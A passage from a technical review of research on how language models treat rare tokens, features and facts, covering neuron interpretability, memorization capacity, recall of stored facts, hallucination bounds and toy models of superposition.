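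The method would also miss a neuron devoted to one rare word. For example, if a neuron changed the loss by 3 nats on one token out of 1,500 and had no effect on the rest, its average influence would be 0.002 nats, a fifth of the score of a neuron that changed the loss on every token by 0.01 nats. The ranking favors neurons that affect many rare tokens, so we can't use it to determine whether a word like "Teotihuacan" has its own neuron.

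### Do the plateau neurons work together?

Liu and colleagues suggest that models handle rare tokens through a coordinated group of neurons that does not form separate modules. They tested this in five models:

| Model | Effective dimension, plateau | Effective dimension, random | Modularity, plateau | Modularity, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
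| Pythia 2.8B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Effective dimension is the number of independent directions needed to account for 95% of the variance in a group's activations, divided by the number of neurons in the group. Fewer directions are needed when the neurons' activations tend to rise and fall together. The plateau neurons had a lower effective dimension in all five models, which Liu and colleagues interpret as coordination.

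But the value also falls when some neurons vary more than others. A hundred independent neurons with equal variance need 95 directions. If ten of them have a hundred times the variance of the rest, 46 directions are enough, even though the neurons are still independent. Influential neurons may well have unusually large activations, so a fair comparison needs random neurons with a similar spread of variances.

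The more direct measurements in *Emergent Specialization* are mixed. Liu and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between the activations of plateau neurons, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. In their appendix, however, the average correlations within the plateau groups are only 0.004 to 0.052, and in GPT-2 Large both plateau groups have slightly lower correlations than the random neurons. Correlation subtracts each neuron's average activation, but cosine similarity does not, so the high cosine similarities could come from nonzero averages rather than from neurons responding to the same contexts.

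Modularity measures whether a network divides into groups with stronger connections inside them than between them. If A(ij) is the strength of the connection between neurons i and j, k(i) is the total strength of neuron i's connections and m is the total for the network, then

Q = (1/2m) Σ [A(ij) − k(i) k(j) / 2m]

where the sum covers pairs in the same group. In *Distributed Specialization*, the connection strength is the mutual information between two neurons' activations, meaning how much one tells us about the other. "Spatial" clustering, the papers' term, refers to this network and not to physical location, since the order of neurons within a block is arbitrary.

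Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau neurons don't form clusters, because they differed significantly from random neurons only in Pythia 2.8B. But the lack of significance in the other four models is weak evidence that clusters are absent, since the tests were small. Modularity was higher for the plateau neurons than for random ones in all five models, and more than twice as high in two of them. If higher and lower were equally likely in each model, all five would be higher only one time in 32. That figure is rough, because the models are not fully independent.

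Liu found better evidence against clusters using a different measure, which includes both positive and negative correlations but ignores weak ones. In GPT-2 XL, the boosting and suppressing plateau neurons had modularities of 0.11 and 0.07, compared with 0.09 for random neurons, and the results for Pythia 410M were similarly close. Whether these neurons form clusters may therefore depend on how one defines a connection between them.

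The last test was whether any attention heads (the separate units in an attention block) send information specifically to the plateau neurons. Switching off the most influential head reduced the plateau neurons' activation by about 8%, compared with about 7% for a random head. Removing every head in a layer reduced it by 42 to 45%, but this would disturb almost any neuron. The attention patterns for rare and common tokens had a correlation of 0.89. If these patterns come from the position where the model is about to predict the rare token, they should be similar, because that token isn't in the model's input yet.

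Both September papers report the same figures and margins of error for attention patterns, despite using different cut-offs for rare tokens, so these figures should count as one result. All three papers have the same lead author, and no independent team seems to have repeated the experiments. Stolfo and colleagues provide independent evidence that some neurons in this layer respond to token frequency, but not that a separate group is devoted to rare tokens.

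### Can people read individual neurons?

The search for a neuron with one rare meaning is part of an older debate about whether individual neurons have single meanings. Many researchers stopped studying individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to inputs that appear unrelated. One explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them.

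*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that neurons are much easier to understand than this suggests. In many current models, a neuron can have large positive or large negative activations, and Cammarata examines each side separately, calling it a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He stresses that these estimates depend on what counts as one job and on how far one looks into weak activations.

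Rare inputs may matter most in a neuron's weak activations. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly for sea voyages in general and the technology of the period. He thinks neurons often develop this way during training, by starting to respond to cases related to the ones they already detect. He found that smaller image models have broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger models have separate neurons for specific kinds. If language models work similarly, a rare concept would often share a neuron with a related but more common concept, and would get its own neuron only in a large enough model.

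In November, researchers at Goodfire, where Cammarata works, followed this essay with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small feed-forward blocks (experts) and a router that selects a few of them for each token. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the selected experts for each token and set the rest to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that was far more important than the others. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

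Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" for two subjects with little in common, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The program is presumably the rarer subject, and the model handles it with a neuron that it also uses for a famous one.

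A neuron can therefore have a simple effect on the output even when the inputs that activate it seem arbitrary. This also makes it harder to define a "rare" neuron, because a neuron may activate in rare contexts and promote a common token. The companion *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* found that selected neurons are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

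Not everyone accepts the broader conclusion. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, asking how many neurons each must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The results for four families without experts were:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
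| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total, which fell from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3 as model size increased. So even if each neuron can be interpreted, following what a large model does with one token may involve hundreds of thousands of them. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched because it processes every token. Counting its neurons raises the share that remains active from 7.8% to about 18%.

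The router may also explain some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons responded to only a few distinct tokens when it looked just at the tokens their expert received. The neurons looked almost as selective when it sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method. That test didn't include the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token's identity.

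Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position in the older debate, arguing that models probably overlap features in the hidden state, where space is scarce, but not in the neurons, where overlap would create too much noise. If that is right, a model can have readable neurons even when its hidden states are crowded.

### What can a 2.9% rise in loss hide?

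The 2.9% rise is an average over tokens, so it can be small even when the loss on a few tokens rises a lot. If a group g makes up a share s(g) of the text and its loss rises by Δ(g), the average rise is Σ s(g) Δ(g). For a model with an average loss of 2 nats, a 2.9% rise is 0.058 nats. The table below shows how large the rise would be if it were confined to some of the tokens.

| Share of tokens affected | Rise in loss for each | The right answer's probability falls by a factor of |
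|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.058 nats | 1.06 |
| 10% | 0.58 nats | 1.8 |
| 1% | 5.8 nats | 330 |

In the last case, the model would lose most of its ability to predict one token in a hundred, yet the average would be the same as in the first case. In the weight decay experiments by Pinto and colleagues, the average loss also understated the harm to rare tokens, though less severely.

Rare tokens might be safe here because Tigges and colleagues choose the strongest activations separately for each token. A neuron that activates once in a million tokens is kept if it activates strongly on that one. The risk is greater for rare cases that depend on weak activations, such as an obscure voyage that the model processes partly with its Titanic neuron, because the weak activations would be set to zero first. Breaking down the loss by token frequency, with ten groups like those Jaiswal and colleagues used,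 would show which effect is larger.

Written descriptions of neurons have a similar weakness. Tigges and colleagues discuss a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. Suppose that one in 200 of its strong activations is for tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would then account for 99.5% of those activations. In a test where half of the passages activate the neuron, omitting tornadoes would lower accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point, even though the description would be wrong every time the neuron responded to a tornado.

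Finding such a mode takes either a very large sample or inputs chosen to be unusual. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post responding to the Goodfire work, suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and on glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that make models behave strangely. Tigges and colleagues partly address this, because their method includes writing new text to activate a neuron, and some of that text produced stronger activations than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. But an automated search guided by the description "Colorado" will mostly produce more text about Colorado, so it is better at confirming a neuron's main role than at discovering a rare one.

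## How do models store facts they have seen only a few times?

Language models store rare facts less reliably than common ones, and small models fail to store many of them. In one test of Wikipedia facts, the strongest models of early 2026 had stored nearly all the rare ones but often couldn't produce them without a strong hint. When a model hasn't stored a fact, it often produces a false one in the same confident tone as a correct answer. This is partly because its training text states facts plainly, and partly because an answer of "I don't know" earns no credit on most tests.

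### Accuracy and document counts

The clearest early evidence came from open models whose training data researchers could search. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) took trivia questions, such as where the poet Dante was born, and counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, in this case Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model (176 billion parameters) correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 such documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000.

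The researchers also measured human accuracy to check whether rare questions were harder in general. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents. This makes it unlikely that the rare questions were just badly worded, although reading an answer is easier than remembering it. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count of either name alone no longer predicted accuracy.

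These counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the documents by hand and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, so a count of ten documents may include only about three that state the fact.

They also tested whether relevant documents cause higher accuracy by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. This removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell considerably on questions that had had many relevant documents, but changed little on those that had had few, because the original model rarely got them right. The documents therefore affect accuracy, but the experiment only compares the full count with zero. Cutting 1,000 documents to ten would have tested rarity more directly.

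For closed models, researchers need a substitute for these counts. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues released PopQA, which pairs about 14,000 questions based on facts in the database Wikidata with the monthly views of the matching Wikipedia pages. They found that models were unreliable on the less popular facts and that looking up documents helped.

Accuracy on rare facts rose slowly with model size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose in proportion to the logarithm of their size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that competitive accuracy would require roughly a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times as many as the largest BLOOM model has.

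### Is a single example worth memorizing?

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) proved that when data is long-tailed, it is worth memorizing facts that appear only once in the training data, even though any one of them may never come up again. Suppose a classifier is learning to recognize birds from n images, and only one shows a certain species. Remembering that image has almost no benefit if the species is extremely rare, but if the species makes up about one in n images, the classifier may well see it again. The classifier can't tell from a single image which case applies, so it has to memorize images of both kinds to avoid missing the useful ones.

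In Feldman's simplest model, the expected error of any learning algorithm is at least

error ≥ lowest possible error + τ · E[m]

where m is the number of examples that occur once in the training data and that the classifier still gets wrong after training. The factor τ is the average true frequency of an item that has occurred exactly once. For 50,000 items that follow Zipf's law and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/n. A classifier that memorizes none of them will make errors about 7 percentage points more often than the best possible one, which has an error rate of about 15% when there are ten labels.

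Anything that limits memorization should therefore hurt performance most on rare cases. This fits the weight decay experiments by Pinto and colleagues, in which strong decay mainly harmed performance on rare tokens. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, lists support for Feldman's theory from image classification and language tasks, but warns that some of the theoretical settings may not resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorized examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

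Feldman's argument explains why memorizing a single example can be worthwhile, but not whether a language model has the capacity to do so. It also assumes that one example is enough to improve predictions on similar cases, but a model that has read one sentence about a person's birthplace may not be able to answer a question about it that is worded differently.

### Capacity per exposure

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured storage capacity with biographies of invented people, to control every fact and how often it appeared. Each person had attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer, which the researchers put into sentences with varied wording. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so a birth city picked at random from 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. One person's attributes take about 48 bits in total,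 given the researchers' lists of possible values.

When a model saw each fact 1,000 times, it could store about 2 bits per parameter, across many model sizes and shapes. With 100 exposures, the figure fell to about 1 bit. At these rates, a model with 100 million parameters could store the attributes of roughly four million people after 1,000 exposures to each fact, or two million after 100.

Allen-Zhu and Li suggest reading the lower figure as the rate at which models store rare knowledge. But all the facts in a given run were equally rare, and a model that saw the same set of people 100 times instead of 1,000 also got a tenth as much training. The comparison therefore doesn't show what happens to a rare fact that competes with common ones.

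They came closer to this in another experiment by mixing the biographies with "junk" text so that only one token in eight was useful. With 100 exposures to each fact, the model stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, it stored only about three quarters as much as it had with 100 exposures and no junk. Putting a special token at the start of each useful passage reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. Labeling reliable sources, for example with a website's name, might therefore help models learn rare facts from them.

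### A threshold for learning

If facts make up too small a share of the training text, a model may learn almost none of them, even with many repetitions. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people with ordinary web text and trained a model with 70 million parameters. Its accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up 10 to 25% of the text, and began to climb steadily only above 30%. At a 20% share, accuracy was still near zero after they extended the training until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

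The model had enough room for these facts. By Allen-Zhu and Li's measure, it could store about 140 million bits, and the biographies would need only about 15 million if their attributes varied as much as in the earlier study. Gu and colleagues argue that facts and web text compete for capacity, and that training tends to use that capacity where it lowers the average loss most.

Suppose a model has a capacity of M bits. Using one more bit to store a fact that occurs with frequency f lowers the average loss by about f bits. Using it on web text instead lowers the loss by the slope of the web text's loss curve. If that loss follows a power law, C + A/Mᵃ, the slope is aA/Mᵃ⁺¹. When the facts are a small part of the text, a fact is worth storing only if

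f > aA / Mᵃ⁺¹

Larger models should therefore learn rarer facts. For web text, Gu and colleagues estimated that a is about 0.28, so doubling a model's size should lower the threshold by a factor of 2.4. In their test with 10,000 people who appeared in the training data at different frequencies, the factor was about 2.2. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the minimum popularity at which models answered PopQA questions correctly at least 60% of the time generally fell as model size increased, though at different rates.

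This account also implies that leaving out some facts can help a model learn more in total. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from biographies of 1.28 million people. When Gu and colleagues kept a random half of the people, so that each one appeared more often, accuracy rose to 37%, but it was near zero when they kept 62.5%.

Gu's model failed after 3,000 exposures, yet in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment more exposures made up for most of the loss caused by junk. The studies used different models and data, which may explain the difference. Web text also contains many patterns worth learning, so it may take up more of a model's capacity than junk, which contains few.

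Real facts also vary in how hard they are to learn, so each may have its own threshold. This would explain why Kandpal and colleagues found a gradual rise in accuracy instead of a sudden jump.

### How common facts help rare ones

Imbalance can help as well as harm, because a model can learn from common examples how to look up facts and then use the same method for rare ones. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small eight-layer transformer on biographies of invented people and found that it learned in three phases. The model first learned how common each attribute value was. Its loss then stopped improving for a while, at the level an ideal model would reach without any information about individuals. It began to learn who had which attributes only after this plateau.

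During the plateau, the attention layers were learning how to retrieve facts. Earlier studies found that an early attention layer gathers the pieces of a name at its last token, much as models assemble split words. The feed-forward blocks then supply facts about that person, and a later attention layer selects the one needed. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau, the new model learned without one.

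With more people in the data, each appeared less often and the plateau lasted longer, almost in proportion to the number of people. Making some people appear more often than others shortened the plateau. It was shortest when a person's frequency was proportional to 1/rankᵅ, with α between 0.6 and 0.8, a slightly more even distribution than Zipf's law. But facts about the rarest people then took longer to learn, so no single fixed distribution could be best for both phases. Starting with a subset of the people and adding the rest later worked better.

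Adding facts after pretraining was harder. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a small network without attention behaved similarly, which suggests that the new facts overwrote associations in the feed-forward weights. Mixing some of the old biographies into the fine-tuning data reduced the final loss of knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop.

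### Do memorized facts have their own weights?

If facts and general skills compete for capacity, they might also use different directions in the weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for such a difference in the curvature of the loss. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction. Averaged over a large sample of text, it should be high in directions that many inputs use. It should be near zero in directions that only a few passages use, because changing the weights in those directions has no effect on most of the sample.

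They estimated this curvature for the feed-forward weights of OLMo 2 7B. For each weight matrix W, they found the main directions v(j) in its inputs and u(i) in the gradients at its output, with strengths μ(j) and λ(i). The curvature for a pair of directions is roughly λ(i)μ(j). They then rebuilt the matrix from the set S of pairs with the highest curvature:

W′ = Σ [u(i)ᵀ W v(j)] u(i) v(j)ᵀ, summed over the pairs (i, j) in S

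This edit removed much of the model's ability to recite memorized passages. It also consistently made the model worse at arithmetic and at answering factual questions from memory. The model could still reason logically and answer factual questions when the prompt contained the answer. Recalling facts therefore seems to depend more on narrowly used weight directions than reasoning does.

The separation is only partial, though. At one layer, the flattest half of the input directions responded about 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, so both kinds of text use them. Merullo and colleagues compared memorized passages with other passages rather than rare facts with common ones, and a passage that a model can recite word for word may have occurred many times in training. Measuring the effect of the edit on rare and common facts separately would show whether rare facts depend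 more on these directions.

### Stored but hard to recall

When a model gets a rare fact wrong, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to try to distinguish these possibilities.

To test whether a model had stored, or "encoded," a fact, the researchers gave the model the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact (typically about 100 words) and stopped just before the answer. In one version the model had to complete the sentence, and in the other it had to answer a question placed after the same text. The fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers were correct in at least one version.

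To test whether the model knew the fact, the researchers asked it four questions without the surrounding text, and it had to pass all four. Two questions followed the direction of the article, such as where a band first played, and two reversed it, such as which band first played at a certain club. The researchers sampled eight answers to every question, both with and without "thinking", which means working through intermediate steps before answering. They always tested encoding without thinking, so that the model couldn't reason its way to an answer.

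GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. To compare rare and popular facts, Calderon and colleagues used the fifth of facts from the least viewed Wikipedia pages and the fifth from the most viewed. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were:

| | Rare facts | Popular facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5 points |
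| Known without thinking, if encoded | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21 points |
| Known with thinking, if encoded | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 points |

Rare facts were therefore almost as likely as common ones to be encoded, but much less likely to be known. Thinking helped more with rare facts, even though these questions don't require several steps of reasoning. In models built for thinking, it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and only about 5 to 20% of those that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps models find facts they have already stored.

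The different pass marks probably exaggerate the gap between encoding and recall. Suppose a model has the same chance q of passing each test on a fact, and the tests are independent. It then passes at least one of two with probability 1 − (1 − q)² and all four with probability q⁴. If q is 0.96 for popular facts and 0.90 for rare ones, this gives:

| | Rare facts (q = 0.90) | Popular facts (q = 0.96) |
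|---|---|---|
| Passes at least one of two | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Passes all four | 65.6% | 84.9% |

These figures are close to the results for Gemini 3 Pro, even though the example assumes only a slightly weaker memory for rare facts and no separate problem with recall. Tests on the same fact are not really independent, so the true distortion should be smaller. Even so, "encoded" and "known" may be two points on a single scale of how strongly a model has stored a fact. Thinking would then recover more of the encoded facts simply because they are stored more strongly.

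Limited capacity explains only some of these errors, mainly those of small models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion, while a growing share of the remaining errors involved facts that the model had encoded. In the strongest models, most errors involved encoded facts, so better recall would help more than additional storage. Kandpal and colleagues' estimate of a quadrillion parameters came from models that answered without thinking.

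However, these facts all come from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in their training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested more obscure facts, such as the research area and a paper of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't answer these reliably. Across 93 open models, accuracy on 1,400 questions of varying obscurity rose with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation. Newer models did not do noticeably better than older ones of the same size.

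Li's method may overstate this relationship because it dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. Accuracy alone also can't show whether a model failed to store a fact or failed to recall it. But the results suggest that there are still many facts beyond Wikipedia that even large models have not stored.

### Why do models invent facts?

A model that lacks a fact may produce a plausible falsehood, called a hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) showed that this can happen even if the training data contain no errors. The argument starts with the Good–Turing estimate, a way of estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large random sample are about people who appear only once, roughly 20% of further statements should be about people who haven't appeared in the sample.

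A model that matches the statistics of the text should then give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. But it has no way to tell which of these are true. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of this probability goes to false statements. With high probability, and leaving out some small terms, Kalai and Vempala's bound is

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration

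Here the singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the total number of factual statements in the training data. It can be much lower than the share of people who appear once. For example, if 80 of 100 birthday statements are about five celebrities and the other 20 are each about a different person, the singleton rate is 20%, although 80% of the people (20 of 25) appear only once.

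The bound concerns errors about people absent from the training data, and the singletons serve only to estimate how many such people there are. A model could therefore memorize every singleton and still hallucinate at this rate.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". If N is the number of training examples and E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, then with at least 99% probability

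error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. They give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, one should expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after pretraining. The full formula gives a lower figure unless N is very large. With E = 364 and δ = 0, the bound is about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for 100 million. For 100,000 examples it is below zero, so it rules nothing out.

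### The tone of a wrong answer

The theorem concerns how often a model is wrong. The confident tone of its answers has a simpler explanation. People who write down a birthday usually know it, so training data contain many plain statements of dates and few cases of someone saying they don't know. A model that imitates this text will also state a date plainly, whether it gives that date a probability of 99% or 1 in 365.

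Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Each answer looks confident on its own, but the disagreement suggests that the model spread its probability over many dates.

Zucchet and colleagues found that a model's probabilities can also be overconfident. As soon as their model began to learn about individuals, it began to make confident wrong predictions about people it had never seen. It was still less confident about these people than about those in the training data, so its probabilities gave some indication that they were unfamiliar, although the text it generated did not.

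Later training could teach models to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scored better on average. They propose telling the model that wrong answers will lose t/(1 − t) points, while right answers gain one point and "I don't know" scores zero. If the chance of being right is c, guessing then has an expected score of

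c − (1 − c) t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when c is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

**Calibration** here means that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text on average. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the loss when one rescales the probabilities of the likelier answers, so ordinary pretraining should push δ towards zero. But δ only measures an average at one threshold, so a model with a low δ can still be overconfident about rare people if it is underconfident about others. Later training can also worsen calibration, as OpenAI found with GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, so the bound applies more directly to pretrained models than to finished chatbots.

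The easiest way for a model to avoid the bound is to abstain. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated, since the training text usually gives an answer. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are therefore not inevitable. A system could answer only the questions covered by a database of facts and decline the rest.

**Arbitrary facts**, such as birthdays, can't be worked out from other information. Birthplaces are less arbitrary because a person's name or language offers clues, and arithmetic isn't arbitrary at all. The bound also requires many possible wrong answers. A true-or-false question has only one, so the term 2/E equals 2 and the bound rules nothing out.

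The theorem also doesn't explain errors on facts that the model has seen several times. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason why pretraining should cause them, and suggest that limited capacity could be one cause. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, most of the strongest models' errors were on facts they had encoded, so the theorem probably explains few of those errors. It is more relevant to facts about people who appear on a single web page or not at all.

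Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model doesn't have to be calibrated to hallucinate. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements that are not in its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's basic assumptions, a model that hallucinates must innovate, and a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds is useless for very large datasets without a further assumption. Das and Srivastava remove this weakness, so more data alone can't prevent hallucination in a model that still innovates.

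The proof still assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for a new sum or a rewording of a known fact. Models produce many new sentences that are true, so the result applies only to new statements whose truth the model can't infer.

### Changing the singleton rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the bound by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with simple models that predict each item in a list of film facts from the one before it. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. This is compatible with the bound because miscalibration rose too.

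They then fine-tuned four small transformers on sets of invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. At lower rates, the models again hallucinated less and learned faster. But the datasets with fewer singletons also had more repetition and fewer distinct people, which made them easier to learn.

The bound also implies that a model could hallucinate less if it were less well calibrated. Miao and Kearns tested this by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times, which made the model overconfident about them. In T5-Small, repeating them near the end of training reduced hallucination by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current language models, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8 to 10%.

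Miao and Kearns measured hallucination in biographies that the models generated freely, not in answer to questions. A model can improve on this measure by writing more often about the people whose facts it has learned best. Repeating a random 5% of the examples adds no information about people missing from the data, so the model could still make up a birthday when a user asks about one of them.

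## Do rare features get directions of their own?

In toy models, a rare feature gets its own direction if the hidden state is wide enough, although that direction usually overlaps more with others than a common feature's does. In narrower models, the rarest features get no direction. Large language models are harder to assess because the tools researchers use to find features also tend to miss the rare ones.

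### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of features and then recover it. The input x contains n numbers, one per feature, and most are zero because most features are absent. A matrix W compresses x into a hidden state h with only m dimensions, and the same matrix turns h back into n numbers:

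h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a learned offset for each feature. The column w(i) of W is the direction that represents feature i. The loss, added up over inputs, is

L = Σ I(i) (x(i) − x′(i))²

where I(i) is the importance that the researchers assign to feature i.

In one experiment, a network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of varying importance. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

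These features differed in importance but not in frequency. Frequency matters in a similar way, because dropping a feature causes an error only when the feature is present. If feature i has importance I(i), frequency p(i), and a strength of 1 whenever it is present, dropping it adds I(i)p(i) to the average loss per input. A feature that is a hundred times rarer must therefore be a hundred times more important for dropping it to increase the loss by the same amount.

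### When two features share a dimension

Suppose two equally important features point in opposite directions along a single dimension, so that h = x(1) − x(2), and the offsets are zero. If only feature 1 is present, h = 1 and the network recovers ReLU(1) = 1 and ReLU(−1) = 0, both correct. It also recovers both values correctly if only feature 2 is present. If both features are present, they cancel, so h = 0 and the network recovers neither, for a total squared error of 2.

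If the features are independent, both are present with probability p(1)p(2), so sharing the dimension gives an average loss of 2p(1)p(2). Dropping the second feature gives an average loss of p(2), or slightly less with a learned offset.

| Frequencies | Chance that both are present | Cost of sharing | Cost of dropping the rarer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 and 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
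| 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.001 |

Dropping a feature causes five times as much error as having two features share a direction if both have a frequency of 0.1, and 500 times as much if both have a frequency of 0.001. If one has a frequency of 0.1 and the other 0.001, the ratio is again only five, because it depends on the frequency of the more common feature.

In the mixed pair, the network loses the common feature in 0.1% of its appearances and the rare feature in 10% of its own. Both contribute equally to the average loss, so the average does not show how much less reliable the rare feature is.

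*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses the same comparison to show that some superposition is always worthwhile when features are independent and each is seldom present. Real features are often not independent, though. For example, "Teotihuacan" usually appears in text about Mexico. If a rare feature appears only with its partner, the network loses both every time, and sharing adds twice as much loss as dropping the rare one. Sharing therefore works best for features that seldom appear together.

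### Dropping rare features or crowding them

Opposite pairs make room for only 2m features in m dimensions, so a model with more features must let their directions overlap at other angles. The squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/m. If E features are present at once, each with strength 1, they add noise with a variance of about E/m to the recovered value of every other feature. With 50 features present and 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation of this noise is about 0.16.

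Such noise does more harm to rare features, because each real appearance is accompanied by many more inputs on which the noise can cause a false alarm. Suppose the network counts a feature as present when its recovered value exceeds 0.5. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the noise alone exceeds this threshold on about 7 in 10,000 inputs. That hardly matters for a feature present in 10% of inputs, but a feature present in one in a million inputs would have about 700 false alarms for each real appearance. Raising the threshold to 0.74 reduces this to about one false alarm per real appearance, but the network then misses about 5% of the real appearances.

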